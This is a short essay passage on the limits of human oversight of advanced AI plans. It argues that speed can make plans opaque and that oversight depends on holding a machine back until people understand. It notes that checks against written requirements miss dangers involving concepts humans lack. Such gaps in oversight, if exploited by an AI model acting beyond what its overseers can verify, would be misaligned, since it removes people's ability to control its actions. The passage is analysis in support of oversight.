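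Under time pressure, a difference in speed can look like a difference in kind. An official who has to approve a plan this week is no more able to understand one that takes decades to follow than one that no human could ever follow. The difference matters only if someone can keep the machine from acting until people have had time to understand the plan.

People can sometimes check work they don't understand. They can trust a computer-checked proof without following the argument, because mathematicians can state exactly what the proof has to establish. Engineers could test a plan for the power grid against some written requirements, such as that no single command may cut off a city, but they could not list the dangers that depend on concepts they don't have.
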